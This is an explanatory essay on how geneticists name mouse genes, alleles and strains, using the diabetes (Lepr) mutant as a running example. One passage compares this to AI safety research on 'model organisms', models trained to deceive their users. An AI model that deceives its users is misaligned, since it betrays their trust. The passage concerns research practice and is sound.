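# How geneticists name genes, alleles and strains, and what a naming scheme for misaligned AI models would need

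## Genes, alleles, strains and the names they need

Genetic nomenclature is the set of written rules for naming genes, the different versions of genes, and the lines of organisms that carry them. The rules matter most where researchers share living material. Perry and Smith (2021) report in *Murine allele and transgene symbols* that in March 2021 an international catalogue of laboratory mice listed 8,300 strains available as live animals and 42,582 as sperm, held at 29 repositories. A laboratory that orders one usually cannot tell by looking which mutation the animal carries or what stock it came from, so it depends on the name for both. AI safety researchers have recently met a similar problem with models that they deliberately train to misbehave and then share with one another.

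### One mutation in two strains

A gene is a unit of inheritance, usually a stretch of DNA that encodes a protein or a functional RNA. A mouse has two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent, and the copies can differ. Each version of a gene is an allele, so a mutation creates a new allele. The animal's observable traits, such as coat colour and blood sugar, make up its phenotype.

In 1966 Priscilla Lane of the Jackson Laboratory, a mouse research institute in Maine, found a mutation that made young mice very fat. Hummel, Coleman and Lane (1972) reported in *The Influence of Genetic Background on Expression of Mutations* that mice with one mutant copy looked normal and mice with two became fat within a month. The fatness is therefore a recessive phenotype, meaning that it appears only when both copies of the gene carry the mutation. A dominant phenotype needs only one mutant copy.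 The International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice's *Guidelines for Nomenclature of Genes, Genetic Markers, Alleles, and Mutations* (2024) points out that, strictly, "dominant" and "recessive" describe phenotypes, not genes or alleles. For example, one copy of the mouse mutation "patch" changes the animal's pigment and two copies kill it, so the same mutation has both a dominant and a recessive effect.

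Geneticists already knew of two recessive mutations that make mice fat, obese (ob) and diabetes (db). Lane's mutation could be a new allele of either gene or a mutation in a third gene. Crossing carriers shows which. If both parents carry one damaged copy of the same gene, about a quarter of their young inherit two damaged copies and grow fat. If the parents' mutations are in different genes, all the young have a working copy of each gene and stay lean. Matings with obese carriers gave 34 young, all normal, which would happen less than once in ten thousand tries if the gene were the same. Matings with diabetes carriers gave some fat young. The team therefore named the mutation diabetes-2J, or db[2J], where J is the registered code of the Jackson Laboratory and square brackets stand for a superscript.

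The first db[2J] mice came from a mixed stock, and their illness took a different course from that of db mice, so Hummel and colleagues began to doubt whether the two alleles were alike. To find out, they bred db[2J] into two strains of black mice, C57BL/KsJ and C57BL/6J. A strain is a breeding population of known ancestry that laboratories keep as a standard stock. These two were inbred, so the mice within each were nearly genetically identical. The team crossed the mutation into each strain, mated the offspring with one another to recover mice with two mutant copies, and went through this cycle five times. An animal's genetic background is all of its genes apart from the mutation under study. Each cross to the strain halved the original stock's share of that background, so about a thirty-second remained at the end, plus a stretch of chromosome close to the mutation that tends to be inherited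 with it.

The same mutation then produced a different disease in each strain. At four months, females with two copies averaged 486 milligrams of sugar per 100 millilitres of blood on the C57BL/KsJ background and 181 on C57BL/6J, while normal mice of both strains ranged from 140 to 190. The groups were small, with six females in one and eight in the other, but their blood sugar ranges did not overlap. Many of the diabetic C57BL/KsJ mice died between five and ten months of age, whereas none of the diabetic C57BL/6J mice died before ten months. The C57BL/6J mice kept gaining weight and secreted very large amounts of insulin. The team could detect no differences between normal mice of the two strains.

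### Four ways a name can fail

Suppose a third laboratory reads about the severe disease, orders "diabetes mice", and receives animals on the C57BL/6J background. The label is accurate, but the experiment will go wrong because the name omits a difference that changes the result. Something close to this had already happened by 1970, when Chick and Like reported that diabetic mice known as "DBM" had a different illness from the C57BL/KsJ diabetics they also studied. The Jackson Laboratory had bred the DBM mice from a cross between the two black strains, and Hummel and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to leftover C57BL/6J genes. They inferred this from the pedigree and did not retest the DBM mice, but the explanation fits their own results well.

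Even "C57BL/6" can be too coarse a label. Breeders have kept C57BL/6J and C57BL/6NJ mice apart since 1951, and the two have picked up different mutations. The review *Genetic quality* describes a study by Bourdi and colleagues of liver injury in C57BL/6NJ mice that lacked a gene for the enzyme JNK2. These mutants seemed to suffer more liver damage than C57BL/6J mice but suffered less than C57BL/6NJ mice, the proper control, so the choice of control determined whether the mutation looked harmful or protective. The distinction also matters in diabetes research, because C57BL/6J mice have a natural defect in a gene called Nnt that largely accounts for their poor handling of glucose. C57BL/6N mice do not have this defect, according to *Parallel universes of Black Six biology*.

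A name can also turn out to be wrong. "Diabetes" was a fair description of what Hummel's group first saw in 1966, but on the C57BL/6J background the mutant mice never develop full diabetes. The name also misdescribes the gene's function. In 1996, researchers traced the mutation to the receptor for leptin, a hormone that helps regulate appetite (*Comparison of Two New Mouse Models of Polygenic Type 2 Diabetes*). Mice with the obese mutation lack leptin itself, which explains why the two mutants look so similar on the same background. The gene is now called Lepr, for leptin receptor, and the original mutation is its allele Lepr[db].

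The strain name was also misleading. "C57BL/Ks" implies that the mice are a branch of the C57BL family, and Hummel and colleagues accordingly wrote of two closely related strains. But the two backgrounds in the 1972 experiment differed more than their names suggested. According to the mouse database MGI (Mouse Genome Informatics), the Ks mice differ from C57BL mice at several places in the genome, probably because of contamination with a strain called DBA. They are now a separate strain, C57BLKS.

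Human genes have had similar problems. The HGNC, the committee that names them, declined to approve a series of RING and BING symbols because they had led some scientists to think unrelated genes were related, according to HGNC's *ASHG01 Nomenclature Workshop (ASHG01-NW)*.

One thing may also have two names. In 1959, seven years before the diabetes mutation was first reported, Falconer and colleagues described an inherited obesity in mice and called the mutation "adipose". Later work showed that adipose and diabetes were alleles of one gene, and adipose is now named Lepr[db-ad]. Until then, a reader had no way to know that papers on adipose and diabetes mice concerned the same gene. MGI's *Leprdb-ad Spontaneous Allele Detail* gives the molecular change as undefined and lists no available stock that carries the allele, so it is too late to compare the two mutations closely.

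The reverse happens when several genes share one name. ARP1 has served as a name for seven different human genes, according to *TrendyGenes, a computational pipeline for the detection of literature trends*. In mice, Arg1 is the official symbol for the arginase 1 gene, but it was also short for "androgen-regulated gene 1", which is now Tinagl1. Juszczak, Pareek and colleagues (2025), in *Protein-coding genes in humans and model mammals (mouse, rat and pig)*, searched a large genome database for such overlaps and found that they could cause confusion over roughly 10% of protein-coding genes in mice and rats and 18% in humans. These figures don't measure how often readers have actually confused the genes, which probably depends on how much context a paper gives.

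### Symbols, identifiers and synonyms

Lepr is a symbol, the short official name that people write and say. Databases also give each gene, allele and strain an accession identifier: a permanent number that carries no description and stays fixed when the symbol changes. The older and unofficial names survive in the same records as synonyms. For the diabetes mouse, the entries look like this:

| What the name refers to | Current symbol or name | MGI identifier | Some synonyms |
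|---|---|---|---|
| The gene | Lepr | MGI:104993 | db, diabetes, Obr, obese-like |
| The first diabetes allele | Lepr[db] | MGI:1856009 | db, db/db, Lepr[db-1J] |
| The strain in which it arose | C57BLKS/J | MGI:2159908 | BKS, C57BL/Ks, C57Kaliss |

The string "db" appears in two rows, once for the gene and once for an allele of it. *Lepr leptin receptor*, the gene's record at the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), contains a less obvious overlap. It lists LEPROT as a synonym of Lepr, although those letters seem to abbreviate "leptin receptor overlapping transcript", the name of a neighbouring gene.

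An identifier avoids most of this. It contains no biological information, so no discovery can make it wrong, and a committee can improve the symbol without changing the identifier. But people cannot remember MGI:1856009 or say it comfortably in a meeting, and an identifier with one wrong digit looks just as valid. Perry and Smith advise researchers to publish the symbol for human readers together with the identifier to settle doubts, as do Juszczak and colleagues.

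An allele's identifier doesn't specify the strain that carries it. MGI's *Leprdb Spontaneous Allele Detail* lists 18 available mouse strains that carry Lepr[db], all with the same allele number. A paper that gives only that number identifies the mutation but omits the strain's genetic background, the same omission that caused trouble for the third laboratory. Whether identifiers stay the same also depends on the people who maintain them. Juszczak and colleagues found a rat gene whose symbol contained a stray space. When the database corrected the symbol in its next release, the gene appeared under a different identifier that had previously belonged to another entry.

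Databases keep synonyms because published papers keep the names they were written with. A 1972 paper uses db rather than Lepr[db] because the leptin receptor had not yet been discovered. VGNC's *Recommended Nomenclature Instructions to Authors* explains that the committee, which is responsible for many other vertebrates, stores earlier symbols so that a search can still retrieve everything known about a gene. However, Juszczak and colleagues count about twice as many gene synonyms as official symbols in mice, rats and humans, and 1,690 of the rat synonyms refer to more than one gene. Deleting the synonyms would only hide this ambiguity, because the papers that use them are already in print.

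### Unique, stable, informative and short

A good name would refer to only one thing, never change, tell the reader something useful, and be short enough to say aloud. No name does all of this for long. The International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice puts uniqueness first and treats the other aims as secondary, which seems right, since the basic purpose of a name is to identify one thing. The other aims still matter to the people who use the names, but they conflict with one another.

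Informative names are hard to keep stable because any fact in a name may later need correcting. The mouse committee warns against calling something a "liver-specific protein", because it may later be found in another organ. Replacing db with Lepr[db] made the symbol more accurate, but the new symbol no longer matched the one used in three decades of papers. In other cases, the committee has kept a well-known symbol even though it breaks the current rules.

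Short names are hard to keep unique. Three letters allow 17,576 combinations, fewer than the 21,617 distinct symbols that mouse protein-coding genes already have. Short names are also hard to make informative. The Jackson Laboratory's standard diabetes mouse has the full name BKS.Cg-Dock7[m] +/+ Lepr[db]/J, from which a trained reader can identify the background, a second mutation and the supplier. The full name is too long to repeat comfortably, so even scientists who know the rules write "db/db" after the first mention. Mouse geneticists cap the combined gene and allele symbol at fifty characters and record the remaining detail in the database.

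### Separate rule books, and a new kind of mutant

Geneticists have no single set of naming rules for all species. Early geneticists made up symbols for their own notes, and researchers working on each organism later met and agreed on conventions. The fruit fly Drosophila was among the first organisms studied intensively, so most present systems are variants of early Drosophila practice, according to the textbook guide Macmillan's *Genetic Nomenclature*. The systems have since diverged considerably. The fly allele ry[502] has its number in a superscript, whereas yeast geneticists write arg2-6 for an allele of the gene ARG2. Sherman, in *Genetic Nomenclature*, let each yeast laboratory number its own alleles, so two laboratories could each have a different arg2-6. Frogs, zebrafish, worms, thale cress and maize all have their own naming authorities. Merging the systems would mean renaming thousands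 of genes and adding another layer of synonyms, and each community already has a literature written in its own symbols.

AI safety researchers now produce something like mutants too. They train an existing base model further until it shows a misbehaviour they want to study, such as deceiving its users. The result is a model organism of misalignment, or "specimen", which other groups can download, test and alter. The same training may affect two base models differently, much as db[2J] had different effects in two strains of mice. A group that retrains its downloaded copy has a new specimen, which can easily go on circulating under the old name. Further tests may show that a label like "deceptive model" is wrong. And when a second group cannot reproduce a published result, it has to determine whether the difference comes from the added training or the base model, just as Hummel and colleagues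 had to determine whether the difference between db and db[2J] came from the mutations or the genetic background of the mice.

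## Mouse genes and alleles: names set by an international committee

Mouse geneticists agreed on written naming rules while they still had few genes to name. Lyon, in *Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice*, counts only 31 known gene loci (positions on the chromosomes) in 1939, when the first committee started work, and about 545 by 1977. Lyon, who had edited the field's newsletter and sat on the committee, thought the early start was an important reason the rules succeeded. It is very hard to get scientists to change disorderly names that have been in use for some time.

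### From a circular letter to a yearly review

Earlier attempts had little effect. Staats's *Nomenclature* describes a scheme for genetic symbols that a committee of the American Society of Naturalists drew up after 1919 and that geneticists largely ignored. At the 1932 International Congress of Genetics, the same committee's chairman passed on suggestions for a permanent naming committee. Delegates did not act on them but later voted to reconsider the problem. The 1939 attempt, which covered only mice, began with a circular letter from the Jackson Laboratory to biologists interested in mouse genetics. It led to a committee of three to draft rules for gene symbols. The members were L.C. Dunn, George Snell and F.A.E. Crew, whom Hans Grüneberg later replaced.

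*In the name of reproducibility* (Mallapaty, 2018) reports that a ballot settled the original rules and that 23 of 43 members voted to base each symbol on the initial of the gene's name, as in dw for dwarf. Only three people drafted the rules, so the 43 were probably a wider circle of mouse geneticists. The drafters also took their rules to an open meeting at the genetics congress in Edinburgh. Dunn, Gruneberg and Snell (1940) published the result in the Journal of Heredity as the two-page *Report of the committee on mouse genetics nomenclature*. A symbol had to start with the same letter as the gene's name, such as d for dilution, and gained more letters only if another gene already had that symbol. Single letters were workable for 31 loci, but by 1993 there were more than three thousand, according to a textbook chapter hosted by Mouse Genome Informatics.

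Naming rules are of limited use to researchers who cannot find out which names are already taken. From 1949, mouse geneticists could check the Mouse News Letter, an informal bulletin that at first came out twice a year. The first issue described mutants called kinky, wobbly, trembler and paralytic, according to Mallapaty, and the newsletters also reported who had moved to whose laboratory. Lyon gives the newsletter much of the credit for the wide acceptance of the rules.

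By the early 1960s, laboratories kept finding mutations that looked like ones already known. The committee, which had by then merged with a separate one for strains, addressed this in its 1963 revision by giving each recurrence a serial number and an abbreviation for the laboratory or discoverer. For example, c[4Rl] was the fourth recurrence of the albino mutation c found by Russell. A laboratory could leave its first find unnumbered, because the numeral 1 was too easy to confuse with the letter l. The diabetes mutation db[2J] has the same form, and most symbols for engineered mouse alleles still combine a local serial number with a code for the source.

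The International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice completely rewrote its guidelines in 2000 to make them clearer, according to its *Rules for Nomenclature of Genes, Genetic Markers, Alleles, and Mutations* (2007). In 2003 it agreed with its rat counterpart on one set of rules for genes, alleles and mutations in both species, which the two committees review every year. The current edition dates from September 2024, and the web version takes precedence over anything in print.

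### Who decides now

The international committee sets the rules and leaves it to Mouse Genome Informatics (MGI), the database at the Jackson Laboratory, to apply them day to day. According to a call for nominees from the Alliance of Genome Resources, a consortium of databases, the committee usually meets in person once a year, at the International Mammalian Genome Conference, and once or twice by video. Members serve for five years and can be re-elected once. In Lyon's time, the committee did most of its work by letter. A small group drafted a proposal and sent it to scientists working in the area for comment, and then the full committee voted.

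Mouse Genome Informatics' *Mouse Nomenclature Archive Page* lists only two members of the group that applies the rules there, Cynthia Smith and Monica McAndrews. Smith also chairs the international committee, which presumably helps it learn quickly about cases that the rules don't fit. But this means that a system for the whole field depends on very few people. That weakness dates back to at least the 1970s, when Lyon was asking how the committee would replace the two colleagues who collected the data on strains and genes if they retired.

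A researcher naming a new gene proposes a symbol to MGI through a web form, and the staff advise on it. The committee also wants every mutant allele submitted to the database for an accession identifier, whether the mutation arose spontaneously or in an experiment. MGI notes that some journals accept only official symbols, so authors have a reason to apply before they submit a paper.

Researchers can reserve a symbol privately before publication, so they don't have to reveal an unpublished result to keep someone else from taking the name. The drawback is that the public database doesn't list every name in use. The committee points this out for numbered series, such as the regions of the genome that affect liver weight. A researcher who finds another such region should ask MGI for the next number instead of adding one to the highest number in the database, because another laboratory may have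 reserved the next one.

The committee does not want a name for everything. For example, a laboratory may publish results from several lines of transgenic mice, which carry foreign DNA in their genome, but only the lines it keeps need standard names.

### Laboratory codes

A laboratory code is a short registered string that identifies the institute, laboratory or investigator that produced or keeps an allele or strain. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine maintain the International Laboratory Code Registry. Their *Life Sciences and Biotechnology Program Area* page gives the permitted length as one to five letters. Most codes have three or four letters, with only the first capitalized. Researchers can get a code from the registry or through MGI. Many papers call them "ILAR codes", after the Institute for Laboratory Animal Research, the National Academies unit long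 associated with the registry.

Some codes stand for institutions, such as J for the Jackson Laboratory, Mit for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Kyo for Kyoto University. Others stand for one person, such as Leh for the geneticist Hans Lehrach. The personal codes go back to the system's origins in 1951, when Snell and a colleague wrote to geneticists about rules for strain names and asked them to choose abbreviations of their own names. Under the 1963 gene rules, anyone who already had such an abbreviation was to use it for mutations too, so the same code now appears in the names of both strains and alleles.

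The codes let laboratories number their alleles without consulting one another. If two groups each make their first mutation in the same gene, both can use the number 1, and the codes distinguish the two alleles. The yeast rules had no such code, so two different alleles could both be named arg2-6. People who share a large institution's code still have to coordinate their numbers, but that is much easier than coordinating with every mouse laboratory in the world.

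The International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice requires each code to belong to the individual or site that produced the animal, and does not allow codes for projects, because a code is meant to identify the original source. A large project may involve several production sites, so its name alone would not show which of them made a given mouse. For example, Velocigene, part of the company Regeneron, made the allele Gstm3[tm1(KOMP)Vlcg] by mutating the gene Gstm3 for a large knockout project called KOMP. Vlcg is Velocigene's code, and the project appears only in parentheses, an option that the committee reserves for projects that produce more than a thousand alleles. After giving the full symbol once, an author may drop the project, but not the producer's code, and write Gstm3[tm1Vlcg] if no other allele has that symbol.

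### How to read an allele symbol

The mouse gene Cftr corresponds to the human gene whose defects cause cystic fibrosis. Cftr[tm1Unc] is the first targeted mutation of Cftr produced at the University of North Carolina. The letters "tm" stand for "targeted mutation", meaning that researchers altered the gene in embryonic stem cells by replacing part of it with DNA they designed. The 1 is the laboratory's serial number for its alleles of this gene, and Unc is the laboratory code. Perry and Smith point out that the superscript is not unique without the gene. North Carolina could have a "tm1Unc" for every gene it has targeted.

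Other symbols add to this pattern:

| Symbol | Gene | Method | Number | Parentheses | Producer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cftr[tm1Unc] | Cftr | Targeted mutation | 1 | None | University of North Carolina |
| Tfam[tm1Lrsn] | Tfam | Targeted mutation | 1 | None | The laboratory with code Lrsn |
| Tfam[tm1.1Lrsn] | Tfam | Targeted mutation, then altered by breeding | 1.1 | None | The laboratory with code Lrsn |
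| En1[tm1(Otx2)Wrst] | En1 | Targeted mutation | 1 | Inserted gene, Otx2 | W. Wurst's laboratory |
| Gstm3[tm1(KOMP)Vlcg] | Gstm3 | Targeted mutation | 1 | Project, KOMP | Velocigene |

The second of the two Tfam alleles was made from the first. Researchers made the first, Tfam[tm1Lrsn], by inserting short DNA sequences called loxP sites into the gene. An enzyme called cre recombinase removes the DNA between two such sites. When the researchers mated these mice with mice that produce cre, the enzyme altered the gene again, and later generations inherited the change. The new allele, Tfam[tm1.1Lrsn], keeps its parent's name and adds a decimal point and a new serial number. The ".1" is easy to overlook, but a paper that omits it may identify a mouse with a broken gene as one with a working gene, because researchers usually place loxP sites so that the gene works until cre removes part of it.

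Researchers often use cre to delete a gene in only one tissue. Offspring do not inherit such a deletion, and the committee gives it no symbol. The mouse still carries Tfam[tm1Lrsn] in its germ line, and researchers have to explain separately in their paper which cre mouse supplied the enzyme and where in the body it acted.

The decimal also records only some kinds of descent. According to Perry and Smith, an allele made by using a recombinase to swap new DNA into an existing one counts as new and takes the next number of the laboratory that made it. One group did this with Col1a1[tm13(neo/hygro*)Jae] and obtained Col1a1[tm2(tetO-Ccnb2)Jvd]. The second symbol doesn't show that the allele came from the first. In 2021 MGI was developing database links between alleles and their parents, which would cover such cases.

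En1[tm1(Otx2)Wrst] is a knock-in, an allele in which the target gene's own control sequences switch on a foreign gene that researchers have inserted. W. Wurst's laboratory replaced the coding part of En1 with the gene Otx2. The parentheses may hold the official symbols of inserted genes that the animal expresses, but not exon numbers, loxP sites, or the marker genes that researchers use to select cells. A newcomer could easily misread the parentheses, because nothing in the format shows that Otx2 is a gene and KOMP is a project.

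### When someone finds the gene behind a mutant

Researchers can use symbols such as these only when they know which gene has changed. They noticed many older mutants because the mice looked or moved oddly, long before anyone could find the DNA responsible. Such a gene takes the name and symbol of its first mutant, with a lowercase first letter if the phenotype is recessive and a capital if it is dominant or semidominant.

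Once researchers identify the mutated gene, they write the gene's symbol first and add the original mutant symbol as a superscript, keeping its first letter uppercase or lowercase as before. Mouse Genome Informatics' *Names and Symbols for Mutant Alleles* gives the example of albino, c, which became Tyr[c] because the mutation lies in the gene for the enzyme tyrosinase. Dominant white spotting, W, is now Kit[W]. Two other alleles of the same gene, viable white spotting and sash, also keep their full old symbols, as Kit[W-v] and Kit[W-sh].

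The change from db to Lepr[db] followed this rule. The rule makes renaming less disruptive, because someone who has read a 1972 paper on db mice can still find "db" in the current symbol.

A researcher with a new mutant may not know at first whether its gene already has a name. Suppose a new mouse resembles the known "shaker" mutants. If tests show that its mutation is in the gene Myo15, the mouse carries a new allele of that gene. In an example from Mouse Genome Informatics' *Quick Guide to Nomenclature for Alleles and Mutations*, such an allele is named "shaker 2 mild", with the symbol Myo15[sh2m]. If the tests rule out the genes responsible for similar mutants, the new gene gets the provisional name "shaker like", or shl. When someone later identifies the gene, shl becomes a superscript on that gene's symbol.

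The committee recommends naming the gene separately from its mutant form, even if nobody had described the gene before. Otherwise the same name would refer to both, and readers would have to tell from context whether a sentence meant the normal version or the mutant.

A mutation can also revert to normal, and the symbol then still includes the original mutation's name. Crb1[rd8+em1Mvw] is a version of the gene Crb1 in which Michael Wiles's laboratory repaired a mutation called rd8. The plus sign marks the return to the normal form, and the characters after it record how the laboratory made the repair. If the repaired gene had the normal gene's symbol, a reader would not know that someone had edited it.

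### Why symbols leave out most of the detail

Putting the exact molecular change into the symbol can cause problems, as with Tyk2[E775K]. A natural mutation in the gene Tyk2 makes one strain of mice respond differently to infection and autoimmune disease. E775K means that the amino acid lysine (K) has replaced glutamic acid (E) at position 775 of the protein.

"Position 775" depends on where one starts counting. Cells can copy a gene into several different RNA molecules, or transcripts, and the proteins made from them may include or lack certain stretches, so the same amino acid can have a different number in each protein. Databases also revise their transcripts as evidence improves. Perry and Smith list the mutation's position in five protein-coding transcripts of Tyk2: 802 in one, 779 in two, 675 in another and 616 in the last. A reader who looked for the mutation at amino acid 775 in any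 of these sequences would find the wrong place, even though the original number was presumably correct for the sequence its discoverers used.

The committee also objects that two laboratories can independently make the same amino acid change in alleles that may differ elsewhere in the gene. A symbol based on the change would give both alleles the same name, even if the numbering never changed. Cftr[tm1Unc] can refer to only one allele, though it looks less informative than a symbol like Tyk2[E775K].

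The committee keeps some details out of symbols, including some it once allowed. In the early 1990s, the symbol for a transgene contained a letter for how the DNA had entered the genome: N for random insertion, R for insertion by a retrovirus and H for homologous recombination. The textbook chapter at Mouse Genome Informatics gives the invented example TgN(RpPgk2)4Cas. Current symbols omit this letter and begin with Tg, as in Tg(Zfp38)D1Htz. If a laboratory puts several different constructs of one gene into mice, only the line numbers distinguish them. Regulatory regions of DNA also receive plain numbers, such as Rr followed by a digit. The committee considers it misleading to name a region after the gene researchers first linked it to, because one region can control several genes, some of them far away.

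The details go into the database instead. MGI links each allele to every gene it involves, including genes that do not appear in the symbol. For example, the deletion Del(3Bglap2-Bglap)1Vari removes a stretch of chromosome 3, and its symbol includes only the two genes at the ends. The database also links it to a predicted gene between them, so a search for that gene will find the deletion.

MGI records the exact DNA change in the notation that human geneticists use for sequence variants. This notation avoids the Tyk2 problem because each description specifies the reference sequence used for numbering. The descriptions are precise but too unwieldy to use as names. Perry and Smith list more than a dozen for a single one-letter mutation, named Adam17[woe] under the mouse rules, after "waved with open eyelids". All are correct, although the altered amino acid is number 265, 284, 102 or 27 depending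 on the protein sequence used.

This is a change from the committee's earlier aims. Lyon's list of its principles in the 1970s included both simplicity and the greatest possible amount of information, which conflict. A searchable database makes it easier to choose simplicity. A targeted allele's superscript now mostly records who made the allele, by what general method, and in what order. Later research is unlikely to overturn these facts. The gene symbol in front can still change, which changes the allele's full symbol.

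### CRISPR in the symbol or in the record

Research communities disagree most clearly about how to treat the method of production in a name. The issue became pressing with CRISPR/Cas9, a technique that directs a DNA-cutting enzyme, or endonuclease, to a chosen place in the genome. The cell then repairs the cut. It may do so imperfectly, losing or adding DNA letters, or it may copy in a template that the researchers supply.

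Knowlton and Smith (2017) explain in *Naming CRISPR alleles* that editing a single target can delete anything from one DNA letter to 65,000, so one experiment can produce many different alleles, each needing a name. By 2017, researchers had used CRISPR or similar enzymes in more than forty organisms, from mice to sugarcane, but the communities studying those organisms had no common rule for naming the results.

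Mouse, rat and frog geneticists include the method used to make a mutation in the allele's symbol. Apoc2[em1Arem] is the first endonuclease-mediated mutation, or "em", that Alan Remaley's laboratory made in the mouse gene Apoc2. The prefix "em" covers CRISPR, two older kinds of targeted DNA-cutting enzyme, and any similar future technology. Different mutations from the same experiment receive different serial numbers. Otherwise "em" symbols follow the same rules as "tm" symbols, including those for decimals.

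Communities that study worms, flies, zebrafish, maize and the plant Arabidopsis kept their existing allele symbols and used the database record to list the method that created each mutation. For example, idm3-4 is the fourth mutation in the Arabidopsis gene idm3, and only the "mutagen" field of its database entry shows that it was made with CRISPR.

The main advantage of the prefix is that someone who reads "em" in a paper knows the general method the laboratory used to make the mutation, without having to look it up. The prefix also helps to identify the allele, since the same laboratory could have both a tm1 and an em1 in one gene. But a reader who wants to know whether the laboratory used CRISPR or an older enzyme still has to consult MGI, and the committee has to define a new prefix whenever a new method fits none of the existing ones.

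A database field can be more specific, and curators can correct it without renaming the allele, but it is only useful if someone fills it in and readers can find it. In 2017 the worm database displayed the CRISPR tag in a special tree view of the record, which a casual visitor could easily miss. Some fly and maize laboratories put "CRISPR" into their allele names, as in the maize allele ms10-CRISPR1. This helps with those alleles, but the rules do not require it, so readers cannot assume that an allele without the word in its symbol was made another way.

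Knowlton and Smith, who worked at MGI, conclude that both approaches allow researchers to find these mutations, but they do not rank the two. If a community had to choose one, the database record seems better, since it can hold the exact technique and does not tie a permanent name to a classification of methods. Mouse geneticists use both. MGI tags every "em" allele with its method and describes the specific enzyme in the notes, so the two letters in the symbol mainly help readers who have only the paper.

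## Mouse strains: names that record ancestry and breeding

An allele symbol such as Cftr[tm1Unc] identifies only one mutation, but a mouse's other genes can determine how severe a disease is, as the diabetes mice showed. Mouse geneticists therefore include the allele symbol in a longer strain name. A trained reader can tell from this name which stocks the mouse descends from, roughly how breeders combined them, and which laboratories have kept the line.

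### Inbred strains

Most of these pedigrees start from inbred strains. *Guidelines for Nomenclature of Mouse and Rat Strains* (International Committee on Standardized Genetic Nomenclature for Mice, 2024) counts a strain as inbred once breeders have mated brothers to sisters for at least 20 generations in a row and can trace the animals to a single ancestral pair. With each generation of this mating, a mouse becomes more likely to inherit two identical copies of a gene, so variation within the line declines. *Genetic quality assurance and genetic monitoring of laboratory mice and rats* (Benavides, Rülicke and colleagues, 2019) reports that up to 2% of genes may still have two different copies after 20 generations, and cites an estimate that near-complete uniformity takes 36.

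Which version of each gene survives inbreeding is a matter of chance. Benavides and colleagues point out that breeders who started again with the same founders would have a genetically different strain after another 20 generations. Nobody can remake a lost inbred strain by repeating its breeding scheme, so a strain's name has to refer to one particular line of descent.

Strain symbols are short strings of capital letters and numbers, and some began as descriptions. According to *Mouse Nomenclature and Maintenance of Genetically Engineered Mice* (Linder, 2003), DBA stands for three coat colour traits (dilute, brown and nonagouti), and C57BL mice descend from the black offspring of female number 57 in the geneticist Clarence Cook Little's line C.

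### How to read C3H/HeH

In the name C3H/HeH, C3H is the inbred strain. The slash introduces a substrain, a branch that breeders have kept apart from the original line or found to differ from it. The laboratory code He belongs to Walter Heston, and H belongs to Harwell, a British research centre. The mice are Harwell's branch of Heston's branch of C3H. Each later holder adds a code at the end without another slash, and each code starts with a capital letter.

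Two researchers, Strong and Andervont, kept C3H mice before Heston, whose code (He) is the first in the strain's name. Mouse Genome Informatics' *Inbred Strains of Mice* credits Strong with developing C3H in 1920 from a cross between a Bagg albino and a DBA male, selecting for a high rate of mammary tumours. According to the supplier Taconic's *C3H Inbred Mouse Model*, Strong passed mice to Andervont in 1930, and Heston received them from Andervont after 35 generations of inbreeding. Heston's mice went to the Jackson Laboratory (J) in 1947, where they became C3H/HeJ, and to the US National Institutes of Health (N) in 1951, where they became C3H/HeN. The supplier Charles River took C3H/HeN mice in 1974, and its branch is named C3H/HeNCrl. MGI now lists 232 members of the C3H family.

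The mouse committee wants the codes to accumulate because genetic differences also accumulate. New mutations keep arising in every colony. Inbreeding eliminates some and, by chance, spreads others until every mouse in the colony has two copies, a process called genetic drift. Two separated colonies will therefore accumulate different mutations even if both are run perfectly.

C3H/HeJ mice, for example, have a mutation in the gene Tlr4 and respond very weakly to lipopolysaccharide, a component of some bacteria that normally provokes a strong immune reaction. The experiments in *TLR4 endocytosis and endosomal TLR4 signaling are distinct and independent outcomes* used immune cells from C3H/HeJ mice as the defective version and from C3H/HeN mice as the normal one. If an immunologist wrote only "C3H/He", readers couldn't tell which mice were used. Similarly, according to Benavides and colleagues,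 C57BL/6JOlaHsd mice lack the gene for alpha-synuclein, a protein central to research on Parkinson's disease.

A colony does not become a substrain the day it moves to a new building. The Jackson Laboratory's *Nomenclature of Inbred Mice* gives three conditions, any of which is enough:

- Breeders separated the branch before the 40th generation of inbreeding, when some of the original variation may have remained.
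- More than 20 generations of inbreeding separate the branch from the parent colony, counting 10 on each side.
- Someone has discovered a genetic difference between the two.

A laboratory can avoid creating a new substrain by replacing its breeding mice with mice from the same supplier every ten generations. But suppliers' colonies also drift genetically, so "C57BL/6J" could slowly come to mean a different mouse. To limit this drift, the Jackson Laboratory chose two C57BL/6J mice and froze hundreds of embryos from their grandchildren, enough to last 25 to 30 years. Since 2005 it has sold only C57BL/6J mice descended from that pair, and it rebuilds its foundation stock from the frozen embryos every five generations.

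Codes show who kept a line, but they are a poor guide to how much it has changed. Two substrains with one code each may differ at a few genes or many. The name also omits mutations that every mouse in the strain carries, because they are part of its standard make-up. The symbol for C3H mice, for example, leaves out the mutation in the gene Pde6b that blinds them at about six weeks, although a behavioural researcher would want to know about it.

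### Counting generations

Breeders write the letter F and the number of generations of brother-sister mating in parentheses after the strain name. The rat strain ACI/N (F159), for example, has been inbred for 159 generations. If the early records are missing, a question mark stands for the unknown generations, as in F?+25. When a mutation appears within an inbred strain, a plus sign divides the count. F110 + F23 means that the mutation arose in generation 110 and that breeders have since mated brothers to sisters for 23 generations. A reader can use the second number to judge how long the mutant line has had to drift from its parent strain.

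The letter N counts generations of backcrossing, which means mating back to the same inbred strain. The first cross between two strains produces generation 1, usually written F1, so the first backcross produces N2. The textbook chapter *Coisogenics, Congenics, and Other Specialized Strains* gives the example N15F8, which means one initial cross, 14 backcrosses and then eight generations of brother-sister mating.

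The committee does not allow these numbers in the strain name, because the name would then change with every litter. It asks suppliers to give the count separately.

### The backcrossing arithmetic

Breeders often use repeated crossing to move a mutation from one strain (the donor) onto the genetic background of another (the host), as Hummel's team did with db[2J]. The aim is a congenic strain, which matches the host everywhere except around the chosen gene.

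In generation 1, every gene has one donor copy and one host copy, so the donor share is one half. A parent passes on only one of its two copies, chosen at random, and the host mate always supplies a host copy. Each backcross therefore halves the expected donor share. At genes that are not linked to the mutation, meaning that they are inherited independently of it, the share in generation N is

(1/2)^N.

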